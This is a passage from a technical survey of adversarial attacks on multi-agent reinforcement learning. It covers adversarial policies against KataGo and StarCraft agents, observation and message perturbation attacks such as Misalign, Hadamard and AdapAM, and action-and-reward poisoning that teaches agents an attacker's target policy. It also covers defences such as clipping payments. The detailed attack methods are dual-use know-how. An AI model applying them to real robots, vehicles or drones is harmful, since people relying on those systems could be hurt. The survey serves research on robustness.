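| Victim after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, so KataGo played at a superhuman level in every row with search. The vision transformer was weaker, roughly equal to the best humans. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents KataGo from recapturing.

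The 42 per cent understates how well the nine rounds of retraining worked, because the last attacker in the series had practised against every intermediate version of the victim, which an outsider could not do. The new attacker is a fairer test, and retraining protected the victim against it only when the victim had time to search. The attacker almost always lost when the victim had 4,096 visits, but at 512 visits it won 81 per cent of games after using less than 5 per cent of the victim's computing power.

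The transformer result rules out the explanation that the ring attack works because convolutional networks evaluate groups of stones too locally. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so training gives it little incentive to explore positions that neither side evaluates correctly.

### Why one objective is enough in a zero-sum game

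In a zero-sum game, the victim's return $J^v$ is the negative of the attacker's return $J^\alpha$. The attacker's two objectives, raising $J^\alpha$ and lowering $J^v$, therefore have the same gradient, so it doesn't have to trade one off against the other. This let Gleave and colleagues train the attacker with a standard learning algorithm and reward it only for winning.

They also chose zero-sum games because optimal play in a two-player zero-sum game secures a fixed average result whatever the opponent does. If an attacker pushes the victim below that level, the victim has made a mistake that a better policy would avoid. In a game such as driving, where everyone depends on others to behave sensibly, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Similarly, in Stag Hunt, which collapsed under PIMbot's attack, no policy can catch a stag without the attacker's help.

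Outside zero-sum games, maximising the attacker's own return and maximising its lead over the victim can require different actions. Suppose the attacker can either gather resources, earning 10 while the victim earns 8, or raid the victim, earning 7 while the victim earns 2. An attacker that maximises its own return gathers resources and does the victim little harm, while one that maximises its lead raids, because raiding gives it a lead of 5 instead of 2.

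When an attacker and its victim need each other to earn reward, an attacker trained only to hurt the victim can simply refuse to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that such attackers reduced every victim's reward to zero this way, which reveals nothing about the victims' particular weaknesses. The paper instead trains adversaries that are not allowed to simply sabotage the game. One of them cut a victim's reward from 240 to 4.6 by exploiting a fixable flaw, the victim's assumption that the two agents would always move around each other clockwise.

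### Maximising the attacker's lead

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, extended adversarial policies to games that are competitive but not exactly zero-sum. Many games fall into this group because a draw may penalise both players, or because players earn points along the way. Their attacker maximises

$$D(\pi)=V^\alpha(\pi)-V^v(\pi),$$

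where $\pi$ is the attacker's policy and $V^\alpha$ and $V^v$ are the attacker's and the victim's expected returns. This is the attacker's lead, which also appears in ADMO, but here the two parts always have equal weight. In a zero-sum game $D$ is just $2V^\alpha$, so the new objective changes nothing.

The attacker has to know the victim's rewards, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic because players can often see wins, kills and collected resources. It doesn't need the victim's observations. Because the victim's policy is fixed, $V^v$ depends only on what the attacker does, so the attacker can learn to predict it from its own observations.

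#### The argument for steady improvement

A large policy update can make things worse, because the attacker estimates its effect from games played with the old policy. Guo and colleagues adapted an argument from an earlier method, TRPO, to avoid this. For a new policy $\pi'$, they define a cautious estimate of the lead:

$$M_\pi(\pi')=D(\pi)+\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\big[A^\alpha_\pi(s,a)-A^v_\pi(s,a)\big]-C\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}(\pi,\pi').$$

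Here $\rho_\pi(s)$ is how often the old policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The advantage $A^\alpha_\pi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is for the attacker than its usual behaviour in that state, and $A^v_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for the victim. $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state.

The sum is only approximate, because the new policy will visit different states from the old one. Guo and colleagues prove that a large enough constant $C$ covers the error, so the true lead is never below the estimate. If the policy doesn't change, the advantages average out to zero and the penalty disappears, so $M_\pi(\pi)=D(\pi)$. Any update that does not lower the estimate therefore gives

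$$D(\pi')\;\ge\;M_\pi(\pi')\;\ge\;M_\pi(\pi)\;=\;D(\pi).$$

The proof guarantees that the attacker's lead over the victim never falls from one update to the next. This doesn't mean that the victim does worse at every step, since the lead also grows if both players gain and the attacker gains more. The guarantee also doesn't strictly hold for the working algorithm, which limits the size of each update by a simpler rule than the proof uses and estimates the advantages with neural networks.

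#### Results in StarCraft II

The change of objective mattered most in StarCraft II, where the new attacker won 98 per cent of games, compared with 31 per cent for an attacker trained by Gleave and colleagues' method. Guo and colleagues explain that players in this game earn many intermediate rewards that hardly affect their opponent. The gains were smaller in the robot games, where the players' interests are more directly opposed.

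In sumo between four-legged robots, neither attacker won often, but the new attacker avoided defeat in about 88 per cent of games by jumping out of the ring, because the rules count a fall without contact as a draw. Hiding the attacker from the victim made no real difference here, which confirms that the attacker was exploiting the rules rather than the victim's perception.

How well retraining worked depended heavily on which attacker the victim practised against. In StarCraft II, a victim that had practised against the older attack won or drew only 4 per cent of games against the newer one. A victim that had practised against the newer attack won or drew 89 per cent of games against it and 99 per cent against the older one. These figures are for attackers that already existed, whereas in Go it was fresh attackers that broke the defences.

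### Attackers that see only part of the game

The attacks above assume that the attacker can see the whole game. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption for games between two teams. The attacker may not see some victims because of obstacles, faulty sensors, limited range or areas it cannot observe. In the paper's formal model, the victims see everything.

SUB-PLAY divides the game into cases by how many victims the attacker can see. With $N$ victims there are $N+1$ cases, from none visible to all visible, and the attacker learns a separate policy for each. Against three victims, it would learn four policies and switch between them during play.

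Some cases occur much less often than others, so the policies for those rare cases would have too little experience to learn from. SUB-PLAY therefore copies some experience from neighbouring cases, with probabilities set beforehand. For example, a policy for two visible victims can learn from moments when one or three were visible. The cases don't distinguish which victims are visible, so seeing a nearby victim counts as the same case as seeing a distant one.

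Ma and colleagues tested the attack in Predator-prey, a pursuit game, and in World Communication. They report that it worked under all three kinds of restriction and did better than Gleave and colleagues' method. A restricted view therefore makes an attack harder but is not a reliable defence. Fine-tuning the victims, or having them switch among several policies, reduced the damage only moderately.

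### Harm from agents that are not opponents

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* removes the contest between attacker and victim. The attacker controls bystanders, such as other cars on the road or extra marines in StarCraft II that belong to neither army. These bystanders have no part in the victims' task and can affect it only through the shared environment.

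A bystander has no score to compare with the victim's, and the attacker may not know the victim's rewards. In the paper, the attacker therefore rewards the bystander for two "failure paths", damaging the victims and delaying their task, using weights set by hand. This is a multi-objective attack with fixed weights.

The attacker learns whether the victims failed only at the end of an episode. To get feedback sooner, it trains a neural network with a memory to estimate a reward $\hat r_t$ for each step from what the bystanders can see. The network minimises

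$$\Big(R_{\text{final}}-\sum_t\hat r_t\Big)^2,$$

so its estimates must add up to the final result. On a map with eight marines and two hostile bystanders, training took 2 million episodes with these estimates and 18 million with a conventional reward.

In StarCraft, the attack cut a single marine's win rate from 100 to 4 per cent. The win rate of a colossus, a large walking machine, against 30 small enemies fell from 100 to 10 per cent. On a simulated highway, the victims' success rate fell from 100 to 12 per cent. The StarCraft victims had trained among neutral units that moved at random, so the mere presence of neutral units does not explain their losses.

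The driving results are harder to interpret because a collision is one way to fail, and a "neutral" car may cause a crash or block the road. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a cleaner design, in which a road that neither can cross separates a robot from a simulated human, so the human can affect the robot only by being seen.

Retraining had a downside here too. In one StarCraft test, it raised the victims' win rate under attack from zero to 80 per cent but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent.

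### What would change if the victims kept learning

Nearly all of these results concern victims that have stopped learning. Even in the nine rounds of Go training, each side's policy was held fixed while the other trained. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker redesigns its own reward as it learns, but the victim's policy stays fixed. Guo et al. and Ma et al. also ran some tests on victims that change, but they designed their methods for fixed ones.

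The assumption that the victim's policy stays fixed is often realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it so that further learning cannot introduce new faults. Ma and colleagues add that a drone may crash if it keeps exploring, and that months or years can pass between updates.

If the victim kept learning, the attacker would no longer face a one-player problem with stable rules, because the probabilities $P_\alpha$ would change whenever the victim's policy did. Guo and colleagues' guarantee would also fail, because the victim's return would depend on more than the attacker's policy. A fixed attack would stop working if the victim faced it often enough. Victims in both the robot games and Go learned to beat a known attacker fairly quickly.

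The attacker could keep learning as well, but in Go, finding new attacks over the nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest using victims that update while an attacker is still searching for a weakness. But the victim would have to play the attacker many times, and in a game with real stakes, a single loss may be all the attacker needs.

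If the victim kept learning, the attacker would also have new ways to do harm. It could influence what the victim learns, as PIMbot does, instead of only exploiting what the victim has already learned. It might even benefit from the victim's attempts to adapt. The retrained StarCraft team lost most of its ability to win ordinary games, so an attacker could provoke similarly harmful retraining and then stop attacking.

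## What can an attacker do who tampers with observations, messages, rewards or actions from outside?

An attacker who controls no agent in the game can mislead a trained team with false observations or messages. If the team is still learning, the attacker can also alter the agents' rewards, or the actions that reach the environment, to teach them a policy that suits the attacker.

### How one false observation spreads through a team

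Suppose an attacker adds a small change $\delta_t$ to what agent $i$ observes. The agent applies its policy to the false observation, and the environment responds to the resulting action together with everyone else's:

$$a^i_t=\pi_i(o^i_t+\delta_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a^i_t,\mathbf a^{-i}_t).$$

The other agents then correctly observe a state that the mistake helped to produce. They trained with a partner that doesn't make such mistakes, so they may also respond badly. If agents share their observations, false information can also reach teammates directly.

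Attacks do the most damage when a task needs several agents at once. In the highly cooperative version of Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents gather scattered food, they can collect food only if all of them act on it at the same moment. Suppose three agents would otherwise always succeed. If an attacker makes one of them err half the time, half of the team's attempts fail. If the attacker makes all three err independently at that rate, seven eighths fail. Attacking one agent therefore does more than half as much damage as attacking all three, so an attacker with a small budget may do well to perturb only one.

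Early attacks on observations required a lot of information. In a model-based attack that Pham, Nguyen and colleagues developed in 2022 and published in 2023, the attacker uses a model of the environment to predict a perturbation's effects. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) list this attack among those that need access to the environment and to the agents' policies, observations, actions and rewards. They then study how much harm an attacker can do with far less access.

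### Making the agents disagree

The first attack, Misalign, needs access only to the agents' observations. In a StarCraft II battle, a team does well by concentrating its fire on the weakest enemy. If small changes to the observations make each agent see a different enemy as the weakest, the team splits its fire even though every agent is following its policy.

Teammates usually observe related things, so the attacker can learn to predict one agent's observation from the others'. It trains a neural network $f$ to do this and uses the average prediction error as a measure of disagreement:

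$$\mathcal L(\mathbf o)=\frac1n\sum_i\big\|f(o_{-i})-o_i\big\|^2 .$$

Here $o_{-i}$ stands for the observations of every agent except $i$. Once the network is trained, the attacker takes ten small steps along the gradient to find perturbations that maximize this error without changing any number in an observation by more than $\varepsilon$.

In the second attack, Hadamard, the attacker cannot even read the observations, like someone who distorts a GPS signal without knowing where the receiver is. It adds perturbations that are at right angles to one another. With two agents and two numbers per observation, it could add $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ to one agent's observation and $(\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$ to the other's. Opposite directions would push two agents further apart, but three cannot all be opposite to one another.

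This is only a rule of thumb, because perpendicular lists of numbers may not make agents disagree about anything important. The construction also works only for lists whose length is a power of two, and leaves any remaining numbers unchanged. In foraging tasks, it changes only eight of the 15 numbers in each observation.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in foraging, six in a simulated robot warehouse and six in StarCraft II. They compared the two with an imitation attack, in which the attacker also sees the agents' actions and trains a copy of their policies to find harmful perturbations. In six of the ten foraging tasks, one of the new attacks did at least as much damage as the imitation attack. In five of the six StarCraft battles, Misalign did more damage at many perturbation sizes, and in two it did close to as much damage as an attacker with full access to the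 policies. Hadamard consistently did more damage than random noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but often did no more than noise in StarCraft.

The attackers in these comparisons learned from 5,000 steps of play. In a separate test, 1,000 steps could be enough for Misalign, and 100,000 did not make it consistently stronger. The imitation attacker has to learn how the agents choose their actions, so it might gain more from extra data, and its weak results may partly reflect the small data set.

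Misalign worked less well when agents saw little of their surroundings, because their observations then had less in common and were harder to predict from one another. Hadamard, which doesn't depend on prediction, matched or outperformed Misalign in the partially observable foraging tasks.

Most of these results come from perturbing every agent. To attack only some agents, the attacker picks those whose observations the network predicts best, on the theory that these observations carry the information most widely shared in the team. Misalign stayed strong as long as it perturbed at least half of the agents. Hadamard, which otherwise picked its victims at random, also did more damage when it chose them this way. The team's return fell by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and by about 6 in each of the other two groups. The further drop reached 57 points in one foraging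 task with two victims out of three, but in a few other cases random choice did slightly more damage.

### Choosing a new victim at every step

AdapAM, an attack by Chen and colleagues, switches between agents but perturbs only one at a time. One neural network takes the state of the game and selects the victim. A second takes the state and the chosen victim and selects the action that the attacker wants the victim to take. Choosing in two stages reduces the number of victim-action combinations that the attacker has to learn about. Both networks are trained by reinforcement learning, and their reward is the negative of the team's reward.

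The attacker then needs an observation that will produce the chosen action. It trains a proxy for each agent by imitation and searches for the smallest change to the observation that makes the proxy choose that action. If the proxy is accurate, the same change usually makes the real agent choose it too.

These are the team's win rates in three StarCraft battles when the attacker intervened at every step:

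| Team | No attack | AdapAM | Random noise for all agents | Control of one fixed agent's actions | False observations for one fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines | 100% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 32% |
| 9 mixed units | 100% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| 27 marines | 94% | 28% | 23% | 39% | 47% |

Adversarial Minority Influence controls one fixed agent's actions. AdapAM did more damage, even though it controls no actions directly. A fixed agent may die early or be far from the fighting, whereas an attacker that can switch targets can always mislead whichever agent matters most at that moment.

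Random noise did nearly as well as AdapAM in the small teams and slightly better in the largest one, where a single agent makes up less than 4 per cent of the team. But the noise reached every agent and made larger changes, so the table's comparison favours it. For eight marines, the largest change to any number in an observation was 0.33 with random noise and 0.12 with AdapAM.

Chen and colleagues call their setting a strict black box, but their attacker has much more access than the attackers in Misalign and Hadamard. It needs the agents' actions as well as their observations to train the proxies, and the game state to choose a victim.

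### Planning a series of perturbations

An attacker can also plan how successive perturbations will work together. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer to generate each perturbation from recent states, actions and earlier perturbations. The transformer processes the last 5, 10 and 20 steps separately, so the attack can respond to a sudden change and still follow a longer plan.

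The attacker also estimates a perturbation's advantage $A$, which is how much more harm it should do than usual in the same situation. Such estimates can be wildly wrong for situations that are rare in the training data. The method therefore replaces $A$ with

$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, an estimate of 0.1 falls only to 0.09, while an estimate of 10 falls to 0.91, so a single exaggerated estimate can no longer dominate.

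He and colleagues mainly attack single agents. In a simulated football game, they noticed that simpler attacks often made the player with the ball lose it, while theirs tended to make the player pass to an opponent. In their one test on a cooperative team, a StarCraft battle with five units, the attacker perturbed the observations of the same unit throughout. Over ten runs, this lowered the team's reward and win rate more than five other attacks did. It also lowered the reward more than an attack designed for teams.

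The paper presents the StarCraft results only as a graph. It tests the separate time windows only on single agents, where using several lengths helped. The team result shows that an attack designed for one agent can also work against a team, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from planning ahead.

### Altering messages

False messages can mislead an agent even when its own sensors work perfectly. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues studied an attacker that alters some of the messages one agent receives. They assumed the attacker has complete knowledge of the victim's neural network, because they wanted to find the worst case.

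The attacks were tested on two kinds of team. In the first, agents send one another their full observations. In the second, trained with a method called RIAL, agents learn when to use each of four fixed messages. The teams played a navigation game, two versions of a game about catching prey, and two versions of Traffic Junction, in which cars must avoid collisions by choosing at each step whether to stop or go.

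#### What to make the victim do

The victim estimates the value $Q(a)$ of each action and takes the best. Suppose its three actions have values of 10, 9.9 and 2. A standard attack only makes the first action less likely, so the victim may switch to the second and lose almost nothing. Standen and colleagues propose two alternatives. With the "maximum loss", the attacker aims for the worst action, which loses the victim 8 in value but may be harder to bring about. With the "weighted loss", the attacker pushes towards every alternative in proportion to how much worse it is than the best action, which here puts about 99 per cent of the weight on the worst one.

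#### Whom to attack, through which messages, and when

The attacker uses one calculation for all three decisions. For each message from agent $j$ to agent $i$, it adds up how strongly the numbers in the message affect its objective $L$:

$$P_{ij}=\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j\to i,k}}\right| .$$

If the attacker may alter $k$ messages, it adds up each agent's $k$ highest message scores and attacks the agent with the largest total, but only at steps when that total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the two messages to agent 1 score 0.9 and 0.1, and those to agent 2 score 0.6 and 0.5. The attacker should choose agent 1 if it may alter one message, but agent 2 if it may alter two, since agent 2's total is then 1.1 and agent 1's is 1.0.

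#### A changed action may do no harm

The researchers report three results separately: how often the victim changed its action at attacked steps, how well the team did its task, and its total reward. In the larger version of Traffic Junction, with up to 20 cars that share their observations, these measures differed enormously. The following results are for attacks at about half of all steps:

| Attack | Victim's action changed | Collisions per episode | Team reward |
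|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.14 | −28.2 |
| Standard objective, victim and moment chosen by the ratio of the highest to the lowest value | 100% | 0.16 | −29.4 |
| Standard objective, victim and moment chosen by the difference between those values | 96% | 15.2 | −188.7 |
| Maximum loss, victim and moment chosen by the new score | 99% | 18.0 | −218.4 |

The first attack changed the victim's action every time but achieved almost nothing, because making a car stop on an empty road is harmless. The second attack altered messages in the same way, but only when the choice between stopping and going mattered.

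The new score also depends heavily on the objective behind it. With the standard objective in place of the maximum loss, the reward fell only to −31.7. This is surprising at first, because a car has only two actions, so both objectives push it towards the same alternative. The explanation lies in the choice of victims and moments. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value between the better action and the other, and let $p=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The lengths of the two gradients are then

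$$(1-p)\,\|\nabla\Delta\|\ \text{ for the standard objective},\qquad p\,\|\nabla\Delta\|\ \text{ for the maximum loss}.$$

If the choice matters a lot, say $\Delta=5$, then $p$ is 0.993. The standard score is almost zero, so the attacker does not attack the car at the moment when a mistake would do serious harm. Under the maximum loss, that moment keeps nearly its full weight.

Which messages the attacker chose mattered much less in this game. With the weighted loss, the reward fell to −210.6 when the attacker ranked the messages and to −219.6 when it picked them at random. In 29 of the 30 combinations of game, team and attack rate, ranking did about as well as random choice or better, but many of these were ties.

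### Why some attacks only delayed success

RIAL teams were much harder to harm. In the prey game with diagonal moves, the new attack with the maximum loss, at its highest frequency, changed the victim's action at 54 per cent of attacked steps. The team's reward fell from 35.5 to 29.7, but the team still caught about 4.1 of the six prey, as it did without an attack.

The team gains 10 points of reward for each catch and loses 0.5 for each agent that tries to catch something and fails, with no penalty for time. Since the number of catches did not change, the lower reward means that failed attempts rose from about 10 to about 22 per episode. Standen and colleagues describe this less exactly, as delaying success.

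In the smaller Traffic Junction, with up to five cars, the reward includes a penalty for time spent on the road. One attack lowered the reward from −1.85 to −2.25 without causing collisions, so the cars must have taken longer.

Teams can survive such attacks by trying again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The team needs $1/p$ attempts on average, and its chance of succeeding within ten is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. If an attacker lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5, the average number of attempts rises from 1.1 to 2, but the chance of success within ten is still 99.9 per cent. The attacker would have to hold $p$ at 0.05 for all ten attempts to bring that chance down to 40 per cent.

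The form of RIAL's messages probably also helps it resist attack. Each message consists of two numbers, either 1 or −1, so the closest two messages are 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1, only halfway to the nearest other message. In both versions of Traffic Junction, the new attacks changed the victim's action at no more than 6 per cent of attacked steps.

Andam and colleagues argue that researchers should report episode length because robots that take longer use more energy and computing power. When agents could see the whole of an 8-by-8 foraging grid, the Misalign attack made episodes 6 per cent longer with the smallest perturbations reported and 286 per cent longer with the largest. The increase never exceeded about 12 per cent when agents on a grid of the same size saw only one square around them.

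### Why attacking more often sometimes did less damage

An attacker can do less harm by striking more often. In the navigation game with shared observations, an attack timed by the victim's highest action value lowered the team's reward from 1.56 to 0.98 when it struck at about half of the steps, but only to 1.26 at three quarters. In the larger Traffic Junction, the team's reward under the new attack with the maximum loss also rose from −218 to −178 when the attack struck more often.

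Standen and colleagues suggest that the teams had settled on policies that were good but not the best available, so a forced change of action can accidentally improve the result. Several attacks on the navigation team at a quarter of the steps raised its reward, in one case to 2.04. An attacker that relies on the victim's own value estimates to find the worst action will also choose badly if those estimates are wrong.

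The thresholds are another possible cause. The researchers set them using episodes without an attack, but an attack changes the situations the agents meet and therefore the scores. Lowering the threshold adds strikes, and an extra strike early on can change the rest of the episode so that later strikes do less harm. The researchers did not test either explanation.

These results don't mean that frequent attacks are inherently weaker. An attacker allowed to interfere at three quarters of the steps could choose to interfere at only half of them, so if it does worse with the larger allowance, its timing is poor.

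### Teaching agents a policy of the attacker's choice

Researchers call it poisoning when an attacker tampers with agents that are still learning. Liu and Lai study an attacker that changes actions and rewards to teach agents a target policy, which gives one action for each agent in every state.

They judge the attack by two totals over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, or $T=KH$ steps in all. The loss counts how often an agent chooses something other than its target action. The cost counts 1 for every replaced action, plus the size of every change to a reward:

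$$\text{Cost}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb 1\big[\tilde a^k_{i,h}\neq a^k_{i,h}\big]+\big|\tilde r^k_{i,h}-r^k_{i,h}\big|\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents, and a tilde marks the attacker's replacement for the original. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An attack is successful if the loss grows more slowly than $T$, and efficient if the cost does too. Both totals can keep growing forever, but their averages per step approach zero. For example, a cost of $\sqrt T$ is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average cost per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the attacker has to intervene less and less.

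This rules out many attacks. If the agents almost always follow the target policy, the attacker can't keep tampering when they do, because the total amount of tampering would then grow in proportion to time. It has to tamper only when they deviate, and make every other choice look worse than the target policy.

#### An example with two robots

Suppose two robots play episodes of two steps. In the first step, each robot waits or goes and receives a reward of 0.2 either way. The robots then enter either a rich room or a poor one. The probability of entering the rich room is 0.1 if both wait and 0.9 if at least one goes. In the second step, they make no choice, and each receives 1 in the rich room or 0.2 in the poor one.

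The attacker wants both to wait, which is bad for them. Waiting brings each robot an expected total of $0.2+0.1\times1+0.9\times0.2=0.48$. If one of them goes, each can expect 1.12. The table gives the expected total for a robot whose partner waits:

| What the attacker does when a robot goes | Robot waits | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| Makes it wait instead | 0.48 | 0.48 |
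| Lets it go but sets its first reward to 0 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Makes it wait and sets its first reward to 0 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

**Changing only actions fails** because the attacker is limited to outcomes the game already contains. Here, robots that wait, as the attacker wants, get the worst outcome. A robot that tries to go does no worse, so it has no reason to learn to wait. The attacker could make waiting more attractive by secretly sending waiting robots to the rich room, but it would have to do this in every episode.

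**Changing only rewards fails** because lowering the immediate reward for going by 0.2 doesn't cancel the advantage of reaching a better room. A reward of −1 for going would be enough, but Liu and Lai require the altered average rewards to stay between 0 and 1, since values outside the normal range would be easy to detect.

The attacker could instead cut the reward in the rich room from 1 to just below 0.45. But obedient robots also reach that room in a tenth of episodes, so the attacker would have to change rewards by an average of about 0.11 per episode for as long as the attack lasted. The attacker also couldn't limit the cut to robots that had chosen to go there, because the theorem concerns attackers whose interventions depend on the current state, not on how the agents reached it.

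Changing both the action and the reward solves the problem. The replaced action removes the future benefit of going, and the false reward removes the immediate one. Each intervention has an attack cost of 1.2 in this example, but the attacker intervenes only when a robot tries to go, and the robots learn to stop trying. They end up with 0.48 per episode instead of 1.12.

Liu and Lai prove that in some games, tampering with only actions or only rewards cannot be both successful and efficient, even if the attacker knows the whole game. They also identify games where one kind of tampering is enough. Replacing actions works if every state has some joint action that is worse for every agent than the target, the joint action the attacker wants them to learn. The attacker substitutes the worse action more often when more agents deviate from the target. With two agents, it does so a quarter of the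 time if one deviates and half of the time if both do, so each agent gains by following the target whatever the other does. Changing rewards works if the target action's reward is always large enough that losing most of it would outweigh anything an agent could gain later.

### Why the cost of the mixed attack stays low

The attack in the last row of the table works the same way in larger games. Whenever an agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and gives that agent a reward of 0. The attacker needs to know the target policy, but nothing about the game or how the agents learn.

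The guarantee depends on how well the agents learn. An agent's regret over $T$ steps, $\mathcal R(T)$, is the difference between the reward it could have earned with the best single policy in hindsight, given how the others played, and the reward it did earn. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average shortfall per step approaches zero.

Under the mixed attack, the environment always carries out the target actions, so an agent's choice has no effect on the states that follow. It only decides whether the agent receives its usual reward or 0. Let $R_{\min}$ be the smallest average reward that any agent gets for a target action in any state. Each disobedient choice then adds at least $R_{\min}$ to the agent's regret, so the agent can make at most $\mathcal R(T)/R_{\min}$ of them on average. Each intervention costs at most 2, one for the action and one for the reward. For $m$ agents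 this gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{Loss}]\le\frac{m\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}},\qquad
\mathbb E[\text{Cost}]\le\frac{2m\,\mathcal R(T)}{R_{\min}} .$$

If the two robots' regret is at most $\sqrt T$, they disobey at most 1,000 times in the first 10,000 steps and 10,000 times in the first million. Agents that learn faster have a lower regret bound, so an attacker can mislead them with less tampering.

The theorem requires every agent's learning method to have a regret bound that grows more slowly than time in any Markov game. Agents with large neural networks generally have no such guarantee, although the attack may still work on them. The target action must also always give every agent a positive reward, because a false reward of 0 does not punish an agent that would have received 0 anyway. The attacker must be able to change every agent's actions and rewards at every step, which is far more access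 than PIMbot's attacker has when it sends rewards as a fellow player. The proof shows that the total amount of tampering grows slowly, but not that it is the lowest possible.

Liu and Lai's black-box attacker doesn't know the target policy, so it first explores to find a good policy to target. During these episodes it controls all the actions and gives every agent a reward of 1 whatever the agent chooses. It then begins the mixed attack. Against V-learning agents trained for $K$ episodes, exploring for $K^{2/3}$ episodes keeps both the attack's cost and its loss growing at about that rate. The attacker would explore for 100 episodes in a run of 1,000, or 10,000 in a run of a million.

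Attackers can also poison training through observations. Andam and colleagues list a 2023 attack by Zheng and colleagues that alters observations during training without access to the policies or the environment. As its title indicates, the attacker manipulates one agent to poison the whole team, and so needs to reach far fewer agents than in the mixed attack.

### Different kinds of budget

Researchers limit their attackers in ways that are hard to compare:

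| Study | What the attacker changes | Limit at each step | Limit over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andam and colleagues | Observations of all or some agents | Each number changes by at most $\varepsilon$ | None |
| Chen and colleagues | One agent's observation | One victim, with the change kept as small as possible | A set share of steps in some tests |
| Standen and colleagues | Messages to one agent | Each message moves by a distance of at most 1 | About 25, 50 or 75 per cent of steps |
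| Liu and Lai | Actions and rewards of any agent | Average rewards stay between 0 and 1 | Total cost grows more slowly than time |

The rows measure attack budgets differently, so a budget that is low by one row's measure can be high by another's. Misalign makes small changes at every step, whereas the mixed attacker can take over an agent completely and is limited only in how often it does so in the long run.

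All of these studies assume a single attacker. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider several attackers. Each has its own budget, and how much of it an attack uses depends on the victim. Attacking a nearby victim might use less than attacking a distant one. The attackers make victims believe they are in the wrong state. They know the victims' policies, which are fixed, so this is an attack on trained agents rather than poisoning.

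The method works backwards from the last step. For every combination of true states, believed states and remaining budgets, it calculates which attack leaves the victims with the least reward from then on. The attackers can therefore tell when saving their budget for later would reduce the victims' reward more than spending it now. In a second version, each attacker gets a new budget at every step and cannot save any of it, so it only decides how to divide the budget among the victims.

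Lu and colleagues tested both versions on a tiny problem in which two attackers target two victims that move among three locations for five steps. In the first version, each attacker had a budget of 10 units for all five steps. Each attack by the first attacker used 3 units against one victim or 2 against the other, while each attack by the second used 1 unit against either. The second attacker could therefore attack both victims at every step, but the first had to ration its attacks. The best plan left the victims with about 51 per cent of their normal reward, compared with about 84 per cent when the attackers chose at random. With budgets renewed at every step, the figures were about 28 and 54 per cent.

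Planning helps the attacker a lot, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of victims grows. Two victims with three locations each have 9 combinations of true locations and 9 of believed ones, which makes 81 cases before counting budgets. Ten victims would have about 3.5 billion. The victims in this model move and earn rewards independently, so one victim's mistake never affects the others. Planning against a real team would have to account for mistakes that spread, and the easiest victim to attack might not be the one whose mistakes do the most harm.

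## What limits the damage?

Researchers have tested several defences against hostile actions, but the defences against false payments are still proposals. Li and colleagues suggest limits on payments, plausibility checks, authentication, audits, and exploration that doesn't depend on payments, but they report no tests of these.

### Limiting what agents can pay one another

Only the sender enforces LIO's maximum payment of 2 in Escape Room. A recipient could apply the same limit itself by counting any larger payment, such as the fake incentive of 50, as 2. With a limit of five steps per episode, this changes the victim's discounted returns in ER(2,1) as follows:

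| What happens | No attack | 50 per step | 50 per step, clipped to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim leaves by the door at the first step | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| Victim pulls the lever and the attacker leaves at the first step | −1 | 49 | 1 |
| Victim stays at the start for all five steps | 0 | 245 | 9.8 |

Clipping makes leaving better than stalling again. But the victim still earns 8.8 more by stalling than by pulling the lever, compared with 1 more without the attack. A lower cap would narrow this gap but never close it, because the attack rewards the victim five times for stalling and only once for pulling the lever. Li and colleagues also propose a budget for the whole episode, which would stop the total added reward from growing with the length of the stall.

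Clipping works better against noise. In the earlier example of a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a payment of 50 raises the number of episodes needed to average out the noise to about 20,000. Clipping the payment to 3, LIO's maximum in that game, brings the number back to 22.

An attacker can also do harm without exceeding the cap. Suppose cooperating costs an agent 1 and nobody may pay it more than $c$. If $h$ honest agents each pay $c$ for cooperating and the attacker pays $c$ for not cooperating, the agent's gain from cooperating is

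$$hc-c-1 .$$

Under a cap of 2, the gain is −1 with one honest payer and +1 with two. One attacker can therefore cancel one honest teammate's offer. In ER(2,1), the attacker is the victim's only source of payments, so a cap can't make anyone pay for cooperation.

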